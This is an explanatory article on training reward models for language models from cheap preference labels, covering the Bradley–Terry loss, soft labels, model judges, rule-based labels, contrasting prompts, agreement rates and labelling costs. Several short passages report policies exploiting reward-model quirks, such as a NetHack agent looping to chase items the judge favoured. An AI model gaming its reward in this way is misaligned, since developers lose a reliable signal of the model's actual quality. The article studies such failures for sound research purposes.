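# Reward models trained from weak or cheap preference labels

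## Preference labels, reward models and the two stages

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, which is higher for a better response. Developers of large language models use these numbers to train or select the policy, the model that writes the responses. They fit the reward model to preference labels, which traditionally come from human annotators who read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Careful human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many projects first set up a cheaper judge, which may be a language model with written instructions, a small model fitted to a few human choices, or a model trained on forum votes. They then train the reward model, which learns at least part of what it knows about quality from that judge.

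Learning a reward from comparisons is older than chat assistants. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an agent acts in an environment that supplies no reward, and a human compares two short segments of its behaviour instead. When the method was applied to language models, humans compared responses, and it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

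### What a preference label records

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The label records only that the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, not why. GPT-4's answer was the accurate one, but it was also longer and more hedged, and a reward model needs many other pairs to learn which of those features the annotators cared about.

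People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, which is the usual argument for collecting comparisons. But their choices are noisy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. So another careful person would often have reversed a gold label, the label that an experiment treats as correct. Any figure for a cheap judge's flip rate (the probability that its label is the reverse of the correct one) therefore depends on whose labels count as correct.

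### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A label compares two responses and a reward model scores one, so training needs an assumption that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers the first is

$$p = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

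The middle step divides the top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the training loss from here by maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed labels are most probable. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this into a quantity to minimise. With $r_c$ for the chosen response and $r_r$ for the rejected one, each pair contributes

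$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) write the same loss as $\log(1+e^{r_r-r_c})$, a form that is about as common.

Developers normally build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the final token into one number. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network stayed frozen, training would be logistic regression on the difference between two such lists. In practice, developers train all the weights, usually for a single pass over the data because further passes cause overfitting.

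The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no predicted probability. Adding a different constant for each prompt has no effect either, because both responses in a pair share the prompt. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

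### Soft labels

A labelling model, the cheap first-stage judge, can supply a probability instead of just a yes or no. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a prompted language model two numbered responses and read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token. Once normalised, these probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, are soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, which could also come from a vote among several human raters. Applying a cut-off at one half turns a soft label back into a hard one, but loses the information about how close the call was.

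Let $q$ be the labelling model's probability that the first response is better, and $p$ the reward model's, computed from its two scores as above. The loss is the cross-entropy between them:

$$L = -\big[\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

When $q=1$, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For any other $q$, it equals the average hard-label loss over a set of annotators when a fraction $q$ of them preferred the first response.

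Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the South African pair, giving GPT-4's answer 1.2 and Flan-T5-XXL's answer 0.4 (both scores are invented). The gap is 0.8, so $p = 1/(1+e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$. If the hard label favours GPT-4, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.371$. If someone had recorded the label the wrong way round, the loss would be $-\log 0.31 = 1.171$. If a labelling model supplies $q=0.6$ instead, the loss is $0.6 \times 0.371 + 0.4 \times 1.171 = 0.691$.

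The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $p-q$, and its sign determines whether a training step widens or narrows the gap. Under the hard label the slope is $0.69-1=-0.31$, so a step widens the gap. Further steps would keep widening it, because no finite gap brings the loss to zero. Under the soft label the slope is $0.69-0.6=+0.09$, so a step narrows the gap, which would eventually settle at $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$, where $p=q$. Two labels that both favour GPT-4's answer can therefore move the same reward model in opposite directions.

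Whether the soft label is the better target depends on whether $q$ is reliable. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's paper on training a harmless assistant with model-written labels, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found soft labels much better than hard ones. They suspected this was because their labelling model was fairly well calibrated, meaning that its 70% judgements were right about 70% of the time. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1. Clamping them to between 40% and 60% gave better results than clamping them to between 20% and 80%. By the formula above, the narrower range limits the target reward gap to 0.41. The paper presents these findings as qualitative observations, so they are weaker evidence than its main comparisons.

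### Pairwise models and reward models

Lee and colleagues prompted a language model that was given both responses together. A pairwise model is any model that takes two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better, whether it is a prompted language model or a network trained for the purpose. A reward model takes only one response at a time.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained a reward model and a pairwise model for the chat characters on Meta's messaging apps. Both started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from the same preference data. Their losses differ only in how the probability is computed. The reward model scores each response separately and uses $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, while the pairwise model uses $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is a single output computed from the prompt and both responses together.

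A pairwise model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Its answer can also change when the two responses swap places. Lee and colleagues found this often enough, especially in smaller models, that they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Comparing many candidates also takes more computation, since sixteen responses make 120 pairs but need only sixteen scores from a reward model. The advantage of a pairwise model is that it can check one response against the other directly. Nie and colleagues used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning. When choosing which version to deploy, they computed win rates with both the reward model and the pairwise model, partly to catch a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's quirks.

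Papers use the terms "reward model" and "preference model" inconsistently. In Constitutional AI, the "feedback model" compares two responses, and the "preference model" scores a single response and serves as the reward. Askell and colleagues, also at Anthropic, use "preference model" for a scoring model as well. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward model" and "preference model" interchangeably, and Nie and colleagues call both of their models preference models. Other papers, such as *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), distinguish "pointwise" from "pairwise" models, which is clearer. Here, "reward model" always means a model that scores a single response, whatever the original paper calls it.

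### What the scores are for

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

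Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the copy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find responses that the reward model overrates.

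Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the policy's weights. Researchers like to use it to test reward models because the instabilities of reinforcement learning don't affect the comparison.

Developers also filter training data with reward models. Nie and colleagues used rejection sampling on recent user traffic to rebuild one of their fine-tuning sets for every new version of the policy. They sampled responses, scored them, and kept the good ones as examples to imitate.

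Preference labels don't fix the overall level of a prompt's scores, which can all shift up or down by the same amount. This does no harm in best-of-N, which compares responses to one prompt. It does no harm in reinforcement learning either, because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions which differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy under the penalised objective. Filtering is safe as long as it ranks responses within a prompt, but a single cut-off across all prompts would rely on comparisons between prompts, which the labels don't provide.

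Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains the policy on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, without fitting a separate reward model. The policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, takes the place of a reward model's score in the loss.

### Which two stages, and what passes between them

Here, "two-stage" means a cheap labelling model followed by a reward model derived from it, with both stages coming before any policy training. The term more commonly means training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it. Liu and colleagues use it this way, with direct preference optimisation as the one-stage alternative. In Constitutional AI, the two stages are supervised fine-tuning on responses that the model has revised itself, followed by reinforcement learning.

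One way to derive the reward model is to have the labelling model judge a large set of pairs, then train a new network on those judgements with the losses above. Lee and colleagues did this with PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. They used the large version to label the pairs and trained the reward model from the extra-small version. They describe this as a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on 182,831 model-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. If the labelling model and the reward model are the same kind of model, the procedure is self-training.

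The alternative is to start the second stage from the weights learned in the first. Between language-model pretraining and the final fit to human preferences, Askell and colleagues added a step that trained the scoring model on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia vandalism. They then fine-tuned the model on a much smaller set of good labels. Wang and colleagues did the same on a far larger scale for WorldPM, training models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange votes and then fine-tuning them on human preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples.

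These routes put different demands on the first model. If it supplies only labels, it can have any size or architecture, it can be a pairwise model, and the developer doesn't need access to its weights. If it supplies its weights, both stages share one network, so the developer must be able to train it further, and in practice it is already a scoring model. The weight route also needs a second set of labels, because without one the reward model would be the same as the first model, while the label route needs only the first model's labels.

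Errors also carry over differently through labels than through weights. If a labelling model favours long answers, its dataset will favour them too, and a reward model that fits the dataset well will learn that preference. If the reward model inherits the preference through weights instead, it starts training with it, and the better labels that follow may or may not be numerous enough to train it away.

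## How the first model is built and what its labels cost

A developer who builds the first model from preference labels needs labels that are much cheaper than careful annotation. Liu and colleagues describe this statistically as replacing the human probability of preferring one response with a model's probability, so the result depends on how closely the two match and how the mismatch affects later training. The labels most often come from a prompted language model. They can also come from hand-written rules, or from generating the two responses with opposite instructions so that one is better from the start.

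### Constitutional AI's multiple-choice question

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking annotators which of two responses was more harmful. They started with prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. People had written 42,496 of these, just under a quarter, and a pretrained language model generated the rest after being shown examples. An assistant they had already fine-tuned on its own revised answers then generated two responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning later started from the same assistant so that, at least early in training, the reward model would score responses like those it was trained on.

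A second language model does the labelling. Its prompt contains a few solved examples, followed by the conversation, one written principle, response A, response B and the unfinished sentence "The answer is:". The soft label comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the continuation, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If it gave (A) 0.30 and (B) 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the normalised label would be 0.75 in favour of A.

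People supply their judgement by writing the principles used for labelling. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen, one of which is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They drew one at random for every label, and the resulting reward model seemed more robust than one trained on labels from a single principle. When trained policies were too harsh, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, which appeared to help.

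That kind of correction is much harder with human labels. The group's older human data probably favoured evasive answers, because the instructions had asked crowd workers only for the more harmless response. Changing the instructions couldn't fix labels already collected, and the human-label reward model used for comparison had to be trained on them.

In a variant of the procedure, the labelling model reasons in writing before it answers. Bai and colleagues used an assistant trained on human helpfulness feedback for this, since it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. The model usually picks a winner in its reasoning, so its probabilities are extreme. The developers had to clamp them to between 0.4 and 0.6, because without the clamp the policy learned to write more extreme responses. Almost every probability lies outside that range, so almost every label becomes exactly 0.4 or 0.6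 and shows which response won but not how close the call was.

People still supplied all the helpfulness labels, which made up about 43% of the reward model's training data. Constitutional AI therefore shows that a project can do without human labels for harm, but not that it can do without human labels entirely.

Bai and colleagues used 438 comparisons that researchers had written and ranked to test whether a language model could judge such pairs. Models reached well over 90% accuracy on the 221 older, easier ones. On the full set, prompted models of up to 52 billion parameters were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and writing out their reasoning helped the larger ones considerably. But researchers designed these pairs to have a right answer, and ordinary pairs of sampled responses often don't have a clear one.

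### Asking in both orders

Lee and colleagues compared their labels with human choices. Their prompt had an introduction, optional solved examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". In the short introduction, they only asked which summary was better. In a longer one, they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human annotators would. When they wanted reasoning, they called the model twice. The first call produced a rationale, and the second took that rationale as part of its input and gave the probabilities of "1" and "2".

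In 2023, Lee and colleagues measured position bias, the effect of response order on which response a model chooses. They presented every pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position twice, which meant it had picked a different response each time. The large version of PaLM 2 did this on 18% of pairs, the small version on 21%, and the extra-small version on 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always chose the first position, while the smaller two chose the second.

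For the averaging step, let $q_1$ be the probability the model gives to response A when A comes first, and $q_2$ the probability it gives to A when A comes second. The label is

$$q = \frac{q_1+q_2}{2}.$$

If $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_2 = 0.3$, the label is 0.6, a weak preference for A. A model that always picks the first position with full confidence produces 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, and a reward model trained on that label learns to score the two responses equally. Averaging therefore makes a verdict based only on position uninformative, which does less damage than a wrong label. This benefit depends on keeping the label soft, because a cut-off at one half would turn 0.51 into 1, even if the only evidence was that the model had been slightly more confident in one run than in the other. With the extra-small model, more than half of the pairs could be affected. Researchers still check for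 position bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising inside model responses, estimates how much of it remains in its judges' verdicts.

With averaging and the best prompt for each task, the large model matched the human choice on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. The plainest prompt was one to three points worse. Model size mattered far more, as accuracy on summaries fell to 73.8% with the small model and 62.7% with the extra-small one.

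Some changes that sound like improvements lowered accuracy. Putting eight solved examples into the detailed prompt lowered accuracy on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Sampling sixteen rationales and averaging the verdicts lowered it from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%, although Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging over five. Lee and colleagues suspected that randomly sampled rationales were worse than the single most likely one. These results come from one family of models from 2023, and there is little reason to expect the same prompt to work best with a current model.

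Small differences in label accuracy may still matter. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the labelling prompt, which produced labels that were 76.1% accurate for one policy and 78.0% accurate for the other. Human evaluators preferred the policy with the more accurate labels 59% of the time. Yet that policy's reward model agreed with held-out human preferences less often, 74.2% of the time against 77.9% for the other. With only two policies, it is hard to say which of these measurements to trust, though Lee and colleagues put more weight on human evaluation of the final policy.

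### Hand-written rules

A rule that counts words is cheaper to run than any language model, but it does not measure what a response means. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) tests how useful such rules are on four preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains about 169,000 of Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons, and MT-Bench contains about 3,300, labelled mainly by graduate students. The other two are versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the responses, so accuracy on them measures agreement with GPT-4.

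They kept the original labels on a small part of each dataset and looked for features that correlated with preferred responses. Those responses tended to be longer and harder to read, with a less varied vocabulary and, in most datasets, more numbers. They turned each feature into a labelling function, a short rule that takes two responses and either picks one or abstains. Other functions searched for phrases that GPT-4 had suggested and, for HH-RLHF, for words from lists of offensive and harmful terms.

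Each labeling function has a coverage, the share of pairs it labels, and an accuracy on those pairs. On HH-RLHF, the length rule labeled 89% of pairs and was right on 52% of them. The list of offensive words was right 60% of the time but labeled only 1.3% of pairs. Hauptvogel and colleagues combined the functions' labels using the label model from Snorkel, a tool for learning from unreliable labels. The label model weights the functions by their estimated accuracies and correlations, and outputs the probability that one response is better.

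The combined labels were right on 53% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 57% and 64% in the two versions of UltraFeedback, and 68% in MT-Bench, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On MT-Bench, the length rule alone was right on 70% of the pairs it decided, which were 95% of the total, so the combination did no better there than choosing the longer answer.

The next step was to train reward models on the original labels plus the new ones. The outcome depended heavily on how many good labels there were to begin with (scores are F1, a measure of classification accuracy):

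| Dataset | Original labels | Score with these alone | Best score after adding rule-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | 56.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| UltraFeedback, first version | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback, second version | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

On HH-RLHF, adding rule-based labels lowered the score whenever there were already 7,000 or more human labels. Adding all 130,248 rule-based labels to the largest set of human labels lowered it from 59.5 to 52.1. On UltraFeedback, the gains came from adding only the few hundred or few thousand labels the label model was most confident about, and larger additions usually helped less.

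The rules seem to have worked best on MT-Bench, where they labelled new pairs of responses from two 7-billion-parameter models. The best run used more than 16,000 of these pairs. All thirteen confidence thresholds beat the baseline, which is decent evidence that the labels helped. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the test set had only 386 pairs and the scores jumped between 72 and 78 from one threshold to the next. The 78.2 is also the best of the thirteen scores on that same test set. The one-point gain on HH-RLHF involves the same kind of selection.

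One of the errors that Hauptvogel and colleagues examined shows what the rules miss. The prompt asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, and the label model picked the response "What year?" over the correct answer, "1867".

### A good prompt and a bad prompt

Contrast distillation labels responses without comparing them. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) make two versions of a conversation by attaching a short description to the assistant's turn that calls for either a harmless or a harmful response. The same language model continues both versions, and the response to the harmless version automatically receives the label "better". The researchers kept the wording of the two descriptions almost identical so that the responses would differ in harmfulness and as little else as possible, because the reward model could learn any other consistent difference instead.

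The argument for this method is that two responses to the same prompt are often equally good or equally bad. Yang and colleagues describe a user who wanted to spread a damaging claim about someone. Two ordinary samples both helped the user, and a prompted judge assigned one of them a 0.577 probability of being better. More than half of the judge's probabilities were even closer to 0.5. The contrasting prompts produced one response that warned against the idea and one that encouraged it, so the label was clearly correct. The drawback is that the reward model is trained on few close calls, which are the most informative examples when labeled correctly.

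Nobody collected human labels for these pairs, so the accuracy of their labels is unknown. Yang and colleagues instead trained a reward model on the labels and tested it on 2,000 human-labelled pairs. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on labels from a prompted judge in the style of Constitutional AI. LLaMA, with 7 or 30 billion parameters, generated all the responses and served as the judge.

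| Reward model trained on | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 7B | Helpfulness, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from a prompted judge | 35.6% | 45.7% | 60.6% | 66.2% |
| Labels from contrasting prompts | 52.4% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 66.7% |

The 35.6% is far worse than chance. Reversing all of that reward model's preferences would have given 64.4%, so it had learned a consistent but wrong pattern. Yang and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues needed solved examples and well over 10 billion parameters to beat chance on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues' main judge had no examples. The contrasting prompts avoided that failure but scored only slightly above chance.

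A second test kept the contrasting pairs but had the judge relabel them. At 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of comparisons on both harmlessness and helpfulness. At 30 billion, that figure fell to 55% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness. The smaller model was evidently better at following two opposite instructions than at telling the results apart, while the larger one could do both. Current models are far better judges than LLaMA-30B, so the case for using contrasting prompts as a source of labels is weaker now than in 2023, though the prompts remain useful for producing pairs with a clear difference.

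*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that a good prompt doesn't guarantee a better response, because the model may misunderstand the instruction and because sampling is random. Its method keeps the two prompts but also has the model score the responses. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) point out that contrasting prompts also may not yield on-policy responses. A policy answering an ordinary question doesn't write like a model told to be harmful, so the reward model trains partly on text it will rarely have to score.

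### How often people agree, and how close judges come

Most of these percentages compare a cheap label with a human one, and people often disagree with each other. For the summarisation data, Lee and colleagues compare their model's 78% with a 2020 estimate that annotators agreed on 73–77% of pairs. This probably makes the model look better than it is, because they measured the 78% only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. For chat responses, *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support assistants, uses 2023 figures as its reference, in which two people agreed about 63% of the time when ties were allowed and about 81% when ties were left out.

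A simple model shows how this disagreement limits a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose every pair has a correct label, and each annotator independently gives it with probability $a$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

With $A$ between 0.73 and 0.77, $a$ lies between 0.84 and 0.87. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore match a single annotator on only 84–87% of pairs. A judge that is right 90% of the time would match an annotator with $a = 0.84$ on $0.9\times0.84 + 0.1\times0.16 = 77\%$ of pairs. However, assuming independent errors overstates the accuracy of both the annotators and the judge if they share a bias. If they all favour longer answers, for example, they will agree more often without being right more often.

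Figures from 2026 for prompted judges run from about 72% to 87%, and much of that spread comes from the tasks:

- In *SABER-Math* (2026), the question is which of two texts is more relevant to a mathematical query. The judge matched human annotators on 78.0% of 200 pairs, with a 95% interval of 72–83%. On pairs that lay at least 50 places apart in the final ranking, it matched them on 86.3%.
- *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports 81.3% on 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, measured against the majority of three annotators.
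- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 86.7%, but for yes-or-no labels on whether a response breaks a given rule, which is an easier format than a choice between two decent answers. The judge was about as consistent with the annotators as they were with each other.
- In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. They agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time, while the judge matched their majority vote on 72.0% of pairs.

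The 16-point gap in the last result overstates the judge's advantage over people, because a majority vote is steadier than any one vote and so easier to match. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also makes a fairer comparison by removing one person from the group and checking whether that person or the judge agrees more often with the rest. The judge did at least as well as the removed person in 84.1% of these comparisons.

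Some of the disagreement isn't error. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), human raters agreed on the overall winner in 246 of 396 comparisons (62%). When they compared the same responses on a single attribute, they agreed in 1,003 of 1,087 (92%). The 62% isn't typical, because 21 of the study's 23 cases were disagreement cases. But the contrast suggests that people largely see the same strengths and weaknesses and weigh them differently. Such pairs may have no correct label, and putting a principle in a judge's prompt then means choosing one set of weights over another.

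Adding more judges doesn't solve this. *LLMAdBench* had eight prompted models judge the same pairs. They agreed on 69% or 73% of items, depending on the condition, and their majority vote predicted human choices less well than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the models share.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues worked out their prices in September 2023. A summarisation pair took 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of written reasoning, and they ran it in both orders. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written, so one label cost

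$$2\times\left(\frac{830}{1000}\times 3 + \frac{61}{1000}\times 6\right) = 5.7\ \text{cents}.$$

Google's annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words for human classification, or 67 cents for a pair averaging 304 words. At these rates, labelling the 92,000 pairs of the summarisation dataset would have cost roughly $5,500 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with people. The human price excludes training the annotators and the higher pay of experts. The accuracy figures are for PaLM 2, not GPT-4, so strictly they shouldn't be combined with the model price.

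Token prices have changed since 2023, but each label still takes 1,660 tokens of input and 122 of output. Order averaging accounts for half of the cost. Long reasoning can cost more than everything else combined. At 2023 prices, a judge that wrote 1,000 tokens in each order would have cost 17 cents per label.

| Source of the label | Cost per label | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 67 cents (2023) | 73–77% with another annotator, summaries (2020) |
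| Prompted model, Lee and colleagues | 6 cents (2023) | 78% on summaries, 69% on helpfulness, 72% on harmlessness (2023) |
| Labelling functions, Hauptvogel and colleagues | Close to nothing once written | 53% on HH-RLHF, 68% on MT-Bench (2024) |
| Contrasting prompts, Yang and colleagues | Nothing beyond generating the responses | Known only for the reward models: 52–56% on harmlessness, 64–67% on helpfulness (2023) |

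The helpfulness, harmlessness and HH-RLHF figures are all based on Anthropic's human comparisons, although the samples differ. On those comparisons, the prompted model is clearly the most accurate of the cheap sources. It can also label existing pairs, such as logged conversations, which contrasting prompts can't do because their labels come from how the responses were produced.

The cost per label also leaves out the human labels needed to set up a cheap source. Hauptvogel and colleagues needed original labels to find their rules and calibrate the label model. Lee and colleagues chose their prompts by testing them on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each task. At 67 cents each, 3,000 human labels cost about 2,000 dollars, about as much as 33,000 labels from the model they prompted.

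## Why a second model is trained instead of using the first as the reward

A developer who already has a judge that picks the better of two responses could use it directly as the reward. There are four usual reasons to train a second model instead. Reinforcement learning needs scores, and many judges only make comparisons. A large judge is expensive to call throughout a training run. The second model can learn from responses and labels that the judge doesn't supply. Fitting it to many noisy labels may also average out some of their errors. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, and some recent projects use the judge directly.

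### From pairs to single scores

Suppose a policy has written several responses to one prompt, and let $q_{ij}$ be a pairwise model's probability that response $i$ is better than response $j$. A Bradley–Terry fit looks for one score per response such that $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ comes as close as possible to $q_{ij}$ in cross-entropy. At the best fit, every response satisfies

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}q_{ij}.$$

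The left side is the number of comparisons the scores predict response $i$ will win, and the right side is the number the pairwise model predicts. If A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.73, and A beats C with probability 0.88, then scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three probabilities. Training a reward model on labels fits scores in the same way, except that a network computes them from the text and can therefore score responses that nobody has compared.

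The other conversion compares each response with $K$ fixed reference responses to the same prompt and averages its win probabilities:

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(y \text{ beats } y_k).$$

This requires no fitting, but the references need to be similar in quality to the policy's responses. If the policy beats every reference 99% of the time, its responses all get nearly the same score. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) uses a single reference and takes the log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, of the win probability $p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this equals the response's score minus the reference's score, so it differs from the response's score only by a constant for each prompt. Log-odds also keep growing where the win rate levels off, from 2.2 at $p = 0.9$ to 4.6 at $p = 0.99$.

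Both conversions lose information when preferences form a cycle. Suppose the pairwise model prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with 0.8, and C to A with 0.6. The Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.69, B 0.14 and C 0:

| Comparison | Pairwise model | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| B beats C | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| A beats C | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The scores reverse the verdict on A and C, and they turn two confident verdicts into weak ones. Each response's expected number of wins stays the same (for A, 0.63 + 0.67 = 1.3), but the scores no longer show which opponents it beat. If A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each with probability 0.8, the scores would be equal, and a policy trained on them would learn nothing from three fairly confident verdicts. Average win rates can be even less accurate, because they depend on the choice of references. With C as the only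 reference, B gets 0.8 and A gets 0.4, although A beats B nine times in ten.

Language-model judges produce preference cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them with GPT-4-Turbo in all four test scenarios, generally more often when the compared models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo was more inconsistent, to about the same degree in every scenario, probably because it couldn't tell the responses apart and relied on biases such as response order. In reinforcement learning, all the responses to a prompt come from the same policy, so they are usually close in quality.

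Whether the loss matters depends on why the cycle exists. If it comes from position bias or chance, a single score removes an error. *ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles as errors and removes them from a judge's training data. But if people weigh different qualities in different comparisons, the score discards real information about their preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids converting preferences to scores by training a policy to win comparisons against other policies, as judged by a pairwise model. In its tests on held-out summary comparisons, a pairwise model peaked at about 78% accuracy, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size. That two-point loss is modest, and the convenience of a score is probably worth it for most purposes.

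### What it costs to keep calling the judge

Comparing $N$ responses in every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or $N(N-1)$ calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For a sense of scale, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a language model from NVIDIA, describes a reinforcement-learning stage that used 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. That stage came before the one with human preferences, but a batch of that size would need the following:

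| Method | Calls per prompt | With 16 responses | Per step of 128 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, both orders | $N(N-1)$ | 240 | 30,720 |
| Four references, both orders | $8N$ | 128 | 16,384 |
| One score per response | $N$ | 16 | 2,048 |

Labelling the 92,000-pair summarisation dataset in both orders takes 184,000 calls to the judge. Comparing all pairs of responses during training would take as many calls in six steps, and having the judge score single responses would take as many in about 90. The dataset also needs labelling only once, however many training runs follow. Lee and colleagues point out that this makes it practical to use a very large judge, because reinforcement learning never calls it. A call to a judge that reasons in writing also takes more computation than a call to a reward model, because the judge generates hundreds of tokens one after another, while the reward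 model reads the response once and outputs a number.

The clearest case for training a second model is *Motif*, in which Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon video game that shows a short text message on 10–20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." They treated the messages as captions and asked the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 which of two showed better play. They prompted the model to write down its knowledge of NetHack and analyse both messages before answering "1", "2" or "none". They labelled 500,000 pairs this way, drawn from about ten million observations of an existing agent at different stages of its training.

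Klissarov and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network, which reads a message character by character, with the Bradley–Terry loss. A "none" answer entered the loss as $\log\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, equivalent to a soft label of one half. Before using the resulting reward, they set the lower half of its values to zero, to reduce noise from the judge's mistakes, and divided each reward by the cube of the number of times its message had already appeared in the game. Without the division, the agent got stuck in loops, chasing armour and weapons that the judge favoured but the agent had no action to use.

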